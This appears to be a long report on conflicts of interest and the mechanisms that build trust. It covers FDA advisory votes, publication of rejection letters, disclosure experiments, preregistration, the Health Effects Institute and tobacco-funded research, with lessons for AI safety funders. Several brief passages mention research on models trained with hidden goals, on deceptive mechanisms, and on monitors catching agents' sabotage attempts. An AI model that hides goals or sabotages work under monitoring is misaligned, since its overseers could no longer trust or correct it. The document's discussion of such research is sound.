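The most informative study of members' votes is by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who also led the study of patient representatives under the name Kanter. Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties, members who had ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval), and members who had ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

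Her results are odds ratios, meaning the odds that a member with ties will vote for the sponsor divided by the odds for a member without ties. The last column converts them to probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
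| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned in 2009, had found no significant link between ties and votes. Pham-Kanter had much more data. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), she found that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were more likely to vote in its favor. Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

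A rule that only counts ties can therefore exclude the wrong people. If a committee barred anyone with more than two ties, it would exclude a cardiologist who consults for the sponsor and four of its rivals, but keep one who sits on the sponsor's advisory board and has no other ties. On Pham-Kanter's figures, the second cardiologist is more likely to favor the sponsor. A better rule would consider what kind of tie each person has and whether they would gain from one particular answer.

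The gap between 1.49 and 1.16, however, is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, judging by the published p-values. The advisory board result is stronger, but the same p-values imply that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. Companies may also pick advisers who already like their drugs, in which case the tie reflects the member's opinion rather than causing it. And a vote for the sponsor may be correct. Pham-Kanter did not measure whether members with ties made better or worse decisions, which Li tried to do for grant reviewers.

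Experts could also exploit a rule that forgave people with several ties, by accepting a small payment from a competitor to offset a large one from the sponsor. Even balanced ties only reduce someone's reason to favor one company over another. A researcher with funding from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI might treat all three alike and still avoid questions that would embarrass the whole industry. AI evaluators who write conflict rules have to address both problems.

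### Who sits on the committees now

In April 2025, then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary cited low public trust when he announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. But these representatives had no vote on the opioid committees, and everyone knew whom they represented. A patient representative whose group takes money from the drug's sponsor can vote, and that conflict is harder to spot.

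The FDA can also bypass its advisory committees. In 2025 it held five meetings of what it calls expert panels. Officials told GAO that these panels are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which is meant to keep federal advisory committees independent and open to the public.

In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, Perrone (2026), in the Associated Press article *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that the members would include people who promote the drugs. FDA staff had also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Fidler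 (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the committee narrowly supported broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or useful.

Financial screening cannot fix bias that comes from existing opinions, because someone can believe in a treatment for years without owning any stock in it. The FDA normally asks the public for nominations, but its regulations also let the health secretary or the commissioner appoint members directly. An official who wants a particular answer could choose people who already agree with it, and the committee would still vote in public and publish its conflict-of-interest waivers.

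Other committees have kept working, and in September 2026 the FDA began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies (FDA, 2026). Makary has resigned, and in December Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

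### Published reasons for saying no

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews, which include trial data, statistical analyses and the reviewers' doubts. These documents can run to hundreds of pages of technical language, as *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out, so few patients or doctors will read them. But a critic with enough time can find out how the agency reached its decision.

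Refusals were much harder to examine. The FDA explains them in complete response letters, which list the problems a company must fix to get approval. For decades the agency usually treated these letters as confidential, and companies chose what to tell the public.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases. The releases covered only 93 of the 687 problems (14%) the FDA had listed, according to RAPS. They covered 16% of the problems about whether the drug worked and 15% of those about safety. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* (2015).

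Some omissions are understandable because a press release is shorter than a letter, but leaving out deaths is hard to defend. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA turned an application away without a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies announced 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 5% of the reasons.

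Nobody outside the FDA could easily repeat these comparisons, because the agency had the letters. That began to change in July 2025, when the FDA published more than 200 of them. This was a modest step, since the drugs had all since won approval and most of the letters were already in the drugs' files, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The FDA took a larger step in September, when it released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

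Investors can now check a company's account of an FDA rejection against the agency's own letter within weeks. In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics. The company announced that the agency wanted clear proof that the drug helped patients live longer, and added that no approved treatment for this group had provided such proof. The FDA had posted the letter on its website by early December. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) advises companies to write their announcements assuming that investors will soon see the letter.

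The letters are also better evidence about the FDA than most published reasons would be. Each goes to a company that knows its own data, employs lawyers and has a strong incentive to object if the reasons are false. Outsiders can also compare letters to see whether the agency holds different companies to the same standard. ARIA's explanation for changing its AI program had neither check. The FDA could still leave out its real reason for a refusal, but it would have to give another that could withstand hostile scrutiny.

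But the policy has been easy to interrupt. The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026, after a law firm filed a petition for a drug company it did not name. The firm complained that companies had too little say and that the FDA had failed to black out some confidential information, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). At a conference in June, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at another firm, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*.

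The FDA confirmed the pause in July, then released 14 letters a few days later. According to PharmaVoice, some were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again, but the agency posted the Summit letter within the next three weeks. The agency is also working on a formal rule, which would be harder for a new commissioner to drop.

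Some of the delay may have an innocent explanation. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, as saying he decided against publishing the letters because removing trade secrets would take too many staff. But a skeptic can't tell whether the FDA is short of staff or has changed its mind about publishing. If the FDA published every letter by a fixed deadline, skeptics could at least notice a missing one.

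### Does disclosure earn trust?

Waivers and financial statements are supposed to help people judge advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment that disclosure could make the advice worse. Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In one version, the guessers knew that their adviser wanted a high guess. The table gives approximate averages.

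| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Volunteer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The volunteers did discount the advice more when they knew about the conflict, guessing $6 below the suggestion instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still went up. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the listener, and may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Later experiments found that people also sometimes follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would seem like an accusation. This pressure eases when they can decide in private.

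Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias. In these experiments, advisers could build a reputation, listeners could punish bad advice, or advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker argue that the experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, or knew that one option was clearly better, so anyone who gave bad advice was obviously lying. Doctors with conflicts, however, usually believe what they tell their patients. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also gave advisers a reputation to protect and still found that disclosure could make things worse.

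Cain and Banker have the better argument where nobody can check the advice. However, Cain was defending his own earlier experiments, and the article declares no conflicts of interest, which shows how little such statements reveal about prior beliefs. FDA committees also differ from the coin-jar experiments, in which a volunteer was alone with an adviser. Agency scientists have studied the same data, other members can object, and the FDA can exclude a member who has a conflict. Advice about which AI safety problems matter most is closer to the advice in the experiments, except that nobody can check it against a known answer afterward.

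Disclosure can also make people distrust good work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigor, and each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health or did not mention funding. Compared with no mention, company funding lowered by 37% the odds that doctors would rate a trial as highly rigorous, and by 32% the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug. Compared with government funding, it cut the odds of prescribing roughly in half. Company funding had this effect for rigorous trials as well as weak ones.

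Jeffrey Drazen, then the editor of the journal that published the experiment, responded that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data, regardless of who paid for it. But a summary doesn't contain everything that matters. A company can choose a weak drug for comparison, or publish its successes and not its failures, and each published trial may still look rigorous. It is therefore reasonable for doctors to trust company-funded trials somewhat less, even good ones. The experiment cannot establish how much less, because the drugs were imaginary and there were no patient outcomes to check the doctors' judgments against.

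The doctors also considered the quality of the trial. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one, a bigger effect than that of the funding. A careful safety study that an AI company openly funds may not be treated the same way, because doctors learn how to judge clinical trials, while most people who doubt AI companies have no comparable training in judging safety research.

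## Preregistration in clinical trials and journals

Organizations usually publish their reasons after they have decided, when they have had time to find flattering ones. Preregistration makes them commit to their reasons before they decide. Medicine adopted it because researchers could measure many things in a trial and report whichever came out well. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

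### Two ways to register a study

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. By 2005, leading medical journals required registration before they would publish a trial. It works like this:

1. Before the trial starts, the researchers enter its purpose, its design and the rules for who can take part. They name a primary outcome, which is the main test of whether the treatment works, and any secondary outcomes.
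2. The registry dates the entry. The researchers can amend it later, but the old versions stay visible.
3. The researchers run the trial and write it up. Under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of journals endorse, the paper should report every planned outcome and declare any changes, with reasons.

A journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. Registered Reports, which psychology journals began offering in 2013, remove that risk:

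1. The researchers send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. The journal accepts the study in principle. It promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers usually register the accepted plan, then carry out the study.
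5. Reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. They cannot reopen the argument about methods or object to the result. The researchers can add unplanned analyses if they label them.

More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by 2021. The earliest known version ran from 1976 to 1992 at a journal of parapsychology, a field that many outsiders view with skepticism.

### Fewer positive results

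*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after registration became routine. It covered 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published later had registered, and 2 (8%) found a benefit.

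The best evidence that registration caused the drop is that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered plan, they could have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have stayed about as high as before.

But other changes around 2000 could also explain the gap, and Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish the cause. They ruled out tougher comparisons as the explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials.

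In their list, 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones judged treatments by indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are often easier to improve than survival. This difference explains little of the drop in positive results, though. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterward.

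Psychology has a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues found that results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The 96% figure is implausibly high because psychology studies are often too small to detect real effects reliably, as Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*. Many would fail to find support even if every hypothesis were correct.

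It is harder to say how much of the gap the format causes. Researchers who expect a hypothesis to fail have more reason to want guaranteed publication, and unusually careful researchers may prefer Registered Reports anyway. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes two other comparisons that found smaller gaps. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of others, while Toth and colleagues found them in 48% and 66%. Both comparisons mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations, so the journal's promise to publish may matter as much as the registered plan. The promise does not seem to attract duller research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and no less novel.

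### When nobody checks

A registered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies in their outcomes, a practice called outcome switching. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

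Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* argued that any interested reader could compare a paper with its plan, but the comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. The team did not judge whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions, so the count measures how rarely anyone enforced the rules, not how many trials were misleading. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that structures such comparisons and could reduce the work.

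Even advocates of preregistration can get it wrong. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that 16 new findings held up well when other teams repeated the experiments. They credited rigorous methods, including preregistration. One co-author ran the Center for Open Science, which hosts a major registry.

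Bak-Coleman and Devezer compared the paper with the project's public records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they pointed out that the original plan was to study a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could make it weaker in later studies. The project's researchers had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although they wrote in the paper that they had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The researchers disputed at least some of the objections and planned to submit a new paper.

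Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes serving as a reviewer in that investigation. She writes that earlier reviewers had complained about missing details of the pilot studies, but the journal published the paper anyway. The public records worked as intended, since two critics could use them to show that the question had changed. But before that, the paper had gained undeserved credibility from being called "preregistered".

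### Preregistration in AI safety research

Researchers can rerun an experiment on an AI model in seconds for pennies, so they can easily keep trying until they get a result they want. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The results showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other settings, so a researcher could have published whichever result they liked.

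Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers need a constraint precisely because experiments are so cheap. Her template asks for the exact model versions and prompts, the rules for discarding answers, and a history of pilot tests. The history matters because a researcher could try 15 prompts privately and register the one that worked.

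Several AI safety studies preregistered their plans in 2026:

- *IatroBench* (2026) tested whether language models cause harm by leaving out medical information. A table sets each registered test beside the one the researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty answers but instead gave GPT-5.2's a high harm score. The table says that under the original rule, five of the six models would have met the threshold for harm, and GPT-5.2 would not.
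- *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments. It warns readers not to treat the fifth as preregistered evidence, and it retracts an earlier interpretation.
- *Alignment Backfire* (2026) preregistered three of its four studies, one of them only after an exploratory stage.
- *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that the evidence did not support its main registered hypothesis.

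These studies preregistered voluntarily, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require it. A founder of a planned alignment journal, replying to a reader under *an alignment journal coming soon*, thought that accepting papers before their results were known was probably a low priority because the journal would focus on conceptual work. Automatic enforcement can also fail. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of how to shrink language models, reports that a program was written to enforce its preregistration rules, but that no evidence was later found that the program had ever run.

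### A specimen agenda

All of these plans, like those in Meta's research on the 2020 US election, cover how to run a study but not why the researchers chose that question over another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to proposing a registered agenda. It would require high-risk AI organizations to register research plans with a verification authority. The registry is meant to catch restricted research, so outsiders would learn little about priorities from it.

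A funder could instead register how it will divide its money and what would change its mind. The example below is for an imaginary alignment funder, the Alder Fund, which has $20 million to spend over two years. It registers its plan on January 11, 2027, before inviting applications.

| Direction | Share | Expected result | Condition for dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40% | By December 31, 2027, a grantee's method identifies the hidden goal in at least 6 of 10 models that an outside team has trained to have one | Fewer than 4 of 10 by June 30, 2028 |
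| Monitoring AI agents | 30% | By December 31, 2027, a monitor catches 80% of an outside team's sabotage attempts and wrongly flags at most 1% of honest work | Under 50% by June 30, 2028 |
| Persuasion and flattery by chatbots | 20% | By March 31, 2028, grantees publish two studies of real users, whatever they find | No company has shared user data by September 30, 2027 |
| Anything else | 10% | No prediction | No suitable proposals by March 31, 2028 |

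Two outside reviewers score each proposal on how much harm the work could prevent (50% of the score), whether the team can do it (25%) and whether other funding would be hard to find (25%). Within each direction, the fund pays for the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out.

*Log of departures.* The fund adds an entry within 14 days of any change. By the middle of 2028, the log looks like this:

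| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Moved 10% of the budget from interpretability to monitoring | Companies have begun letting agents work unsupervised for days |
| July 5, 2028 | Kept funding interpretability, although the best method identified only 3 of 10 hidden goals | The test models were harder than expected |

### What the plan would expose

The plan makes decisions like the second entry visible. Without a registered threshold, the fund could have announced that interpretability researchers had uncovered three hidden goals, and few outsiders would have known that it had promised to stop at that level. The plan would also make it harder to quietly drop the persuasion studies after they embarrassed a friendly company, or to rewrite the selection criteria after a friend had applied.

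Preregistration would not correct a plan that was biased when the fund wrote it. Suppose the fund's main donor owns stock in an AI company. The fund might favor research on monitoring, which companies need to sell agents, and leave out research on whether companies should slow down. It could then follow the plan for two years without logging a single change, and the agenda would still be self-serving. If the fund had to list the directions it rejected and explain why, critics could at least dispute those choices.

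The fund could also set easy targets. If its grantees had already identified seven hidden goals in private tests, its prediction of six would prove nothing. Vaccaro's pilot history suggests requiring the fund to declare the results it has seen and the grants it has already promised. A dishonest funder could lie about both, but a grantee might later reveal the lie.

Registering a plan is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, and following the plan against one's own interests is much stronger evidence. Suppose the skeptic starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a funder is impartial, and, again with invented figures, that 50% of impartial funders and 40% of self-serving ones would register an agenda. Registration raises the probability only to about 24%. Now suppose the founder's favorite direction misses its target and the fund drops it on the promised date. If 60% of impartial funders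 would do that, but only 10% of self-serving ones, the probability rises to about 65%.

Someone still has to compare the plan with the grants. This should be easier than COMPare's work, because the plan is short and many funders publish their grants. The main risk is relabeling, the budget equivalent of outcome switching. For example, a fund could call a monitoring grant "interpretability" to make its spending appear to match the plan. An outside checker could guard against this by classifying the grants without seeing the fund's labels. Companies are harder to check, because outsiders cannot see how they divide staff and computing power. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power is an example.

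### Changing the plan

AI safety researchers could fairly object that any two-year plan will be out of date within months. ARIA, for example, changed its Safeguarded AI program five months after inviting bids. A funder that feels bound by its plan might keep paying for work that no longer matters. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar complaint about COMPare, writing that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship".

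But COMPare did not count a changed outcome as an error if the paper declared it. The guide by FORRT, a group that promotes open research, likewise accepts departures from the plan if researchers list them all and explain how they affected the results. A funder can do the same and date each change. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) offers a simple model, a public "Statement of Transparent Changes" that records when the researchers modified their plan. Funders can also plan some changes in advance, as Vaccaro suggests for experiments. For example, the Alder Fund could promise to move 10% of its budget to monitoring if agents pass a named test.

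Aaron Scher, in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, also worries that a registry could draw attention to dangerous research, or reveal it through conspicuous gaps. He concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits. A funder's agenda carries less of this risk because it can name a direction without describing the experiments. But it gives applicants an incentive to design their work around the published targets, which is one reason to have outsiders build the tests.

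A funder could still give a plausible reason for every departure from its plan, but a long log might reveal a pattern that a single entry rarely would. Suppose a fund moved money between organizations ten times in three years, and nine of the moves favored groups where its staff used to work. If each move had been equally likely to favor those groups or not, the chance of nine or more doing so would be about 1%. The fund might have a good explanation, such as that its staff came from the best groups, but it would have to give one. Such patterns would show up sooner in a fast-moving field, where plans change more often.

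## Two industry-funded research bodies, on air pollution and on tobacco

A registered plan is little help if the donor has shaped it from the start. The usual remedy is a firewall between the donor and funding decisions, and two American industries paid for research bodies that appeared to have one. Vehicle makers have helped fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, since 1980. Cigarette companies funded the Council for Tobacco Research from 1954 until the late 1990s. Both had boards of respected scientists and gave grants to university researchers. Regulators came to rely on research that HEI had checked, but a federal judge found that the cigarette companies had used the Council in a conspiracy to deceive the public.

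### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), did not trust each other's research. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay jointly for HEI, a research body that both sides could believe. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

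The EPA traditionally supplies half of the core budget and industry the other half. In 2000 the industry half came from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. If they had shared it equally, each would have supplied less than 2% of the core budget, so losing any one of them would have done little damage.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors must accept the members of HEI's board of directors. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee invites proposals, chooses among them and oversees the studies. The Review Committee judges the finished work and, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, has no role in selecting or overseeing it. Scientists who had picked a study and supervised it for years might be reluctant to say it had failed.

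HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from serving on either committee, applying for grants or taking part in funding decisions. Reviewers with ties to an applicant leave the room, as they do at the National Institutes of Health.

HEI also publishes every result, whichever side it helps, along with the Review Committee's commentary. Its researchers can publish in journals too, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. This matters because a sponsor that could choose what to publish might release only the studies that found no harm, even if its product is harmful. If it paid for ten studies, each with a 70% chance of detecting the harm, on average seven would find it and three would not.

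### Checking the Six Cities study

In its best-known project, HEI tested two studies that the EPA had partly relied on in 1997 to set expensive new limits on fine-particle pollution. The Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger one that used American Cancer Society data had both found higher death rates in places with more of these particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted to check the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

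In April 1997 James Ware, a Harvard dean and one of the Six Cities researchers, asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis. The Cancer Society later asked it to include the second study. The institute's account, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), describes the steps:

1. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It did not consider anyone who had worked on the two studies. It was willing to consider people who had spoken publicly about the new limits, after looking at what they had said and in what tone.
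2. The experts invited teams to apply, and 13 did. After judging the applicants' skills, the experts looked for conflicts, such as advocacy about the limits, a post at Harvard or a part in writing the EPA's summary of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
3. The original researchers gave the team full access to their data under a confidentiality agreement. They answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis.
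4. The team wrote a plan. Specialists from industry, government, universities and nonprofits commented on it, and HEI presented it for public comment in April 1998.
5. Auditors checked a sample of the original records, and the team tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether other methods would change them.
6. A separate panel, which included members of the Review Committee, reviewed the work and published a commentary.

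The table compares the results. A relative risk of 1.26 means that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

| Study | Adults followed | Original relative risk | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The auditors found a few errors, none of them material. The link between particles and deaths also remained under the other methods, though some weakened it. In the Cancer Society data, it shrank when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, or for the similarity of neighboring cities. In the Six Cities data, it shrank substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the general decline in particle levels over the years. The review panel warned that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution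 causes deaths.

The sulfur dioxide result is a good sign of impartiality. It suggested that the EPA might be blaming particles for some deaths that had another cause, so a body that wanted to please the EPA would have had reason to leave it out. This one reported it and also confirmed the main finding, which it would hardly have done to please industry.

Regulators accepted the reanalysis. The Cancer Society study was central to US particle limits, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). Vehicle makers kept funding HEI, which published an extended analysis in 2009 suggesting that particles might increase deaths from heart disease much more than researchers had thought.

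Some opponents of the limits never changed their minds. In *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Arnett (2010) argued that the limits had cost at least $70 billion a year with no benefit to public health. But Arnett used the original figures of 1.26 and 1.17 and objected that they showed only a weak association, whereas critics in 1997 had doubted the figures themselves.

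Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* criticized the data instead, pointing out that the Cancer Society had collected them through 70,000 volunteers, not trained staff. A reanalysis can do little to answer that criticism, because it starts from the same records. The participants' files also stayed confidential, so critics could keep calling the work "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts. HEI had asked critics to trust an intermediary instead of seeing the files themselves, and some refused.

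### The Council for Tobacco Research

On December 14, 1953, the heads of the six largest cigarette makers met secretly at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*. Popular magazines had begun to report research that linked smoking to cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, the head of a public relations company, persuaded the cigarette makers that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they founded the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research.

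The Council looked respectable. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had run a national cancer charity, and a board of outside scientists chose who received its ordinary grants. A filing from the Department of Justice's later lawsuit against the industry covers the Surgeon General's citations of Council-funded research in one section and criticisms of the research's relevance in another. The citations and the criticisms are compatible, because a careful study of how tumors grow can be worth citing without helping anyone decide whether to stop smoking.

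The Council also ran "special projects", which did not go through the scientific board. In its proposed findings for the lawsuit, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that industry lawyers recommended projects to fund, the companies approved them, and a committee of the companies' lawyers received reports on them. In an earlier dispute over documents, the federal court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) said that the industry selected these projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry".

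In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in the Justice Department's case. Her opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris* discusses the special projects in a chapter on research that executives and lawyers directed, next to a section on developing witnesses. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her as writing that lawyers had told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake". Jurist's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009) reports that her findings drew on 14,000 documents, live testimony from 84 witnesses and written testimony from 162, and that an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

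The tobacco industry could benefit from its scientists' research even if they were honest. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from the court's opinion, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He said this included encouraging "objective scientific research". As long as research continued, the companies could present the question as open.

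Research on other causes of disease served the same purpose. In the 1990s, Philip Morris tried to rebut evidence that secondhand smoke harmed children by pointing to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking as other explanations for their breathing problems. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* found that the Center for Indoor Air Research, another tobacco industry body, took the same approach when it funded research on asthma in inner-city housing. A draft from 1997 gave sensible reasons for such work, including that asthma was becoming more common and could kill. Damp and infections do make asthma worse, so all of these studies could have been accurate. The bias lay in which causes the industry paid people to study, as with Coca-Cola's funding of research on sedentary living.

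Most of this came to light only after whistleblowers and lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. The first academic study of those documents appeared in 1995, about forty years after the Council began. Until then, an outsider would have seen a scientific board, university grantees and a long list of publications. A scientific board therefore gives a skeptic very little reason to trust an organization, because a self-serving industry was happy to set one up.

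In 1998 the companies agreed in a legal settlement with US states to dissolve the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Kessler's ruling later banned the companies from re-creating these bodies in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation planned to fund research on how to help smokers quit or switch to less harmful products. It had its own board and written rules to keep the company out of its decisions. Its president, Derek Yach, had led the World Health Organization's work on tobacco and helped create the international treaty on tobacco control.

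The World Health Organization (WHO) announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and urged governments not to either. The treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, and the WHO saw a basic conflict between those interests and public health. It pointed out that the company was still selling cigarettes and fighting measures that reduce smoking. The WHO accepted that some questions about less harmful products were unanswered, but said tobacco companies should not fund the research to answer them.

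The tobacco industry's record made this position easier to defend. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document that a tobacco company commissioned or received. The document showed that companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off regulation and gain credibility with officials. Programs supposedly meant to discourage young people from smoking had a similar purpose.

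The WHO could also have pointed to research on e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a review of 94 publications in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco industry funding. The studies may have examined different questions, so the gap does not prove that anyone falsified a result. But if the industry can get such different answers by choosing the questions, a rule against interfering with results would not have addressed the WHO's objection.

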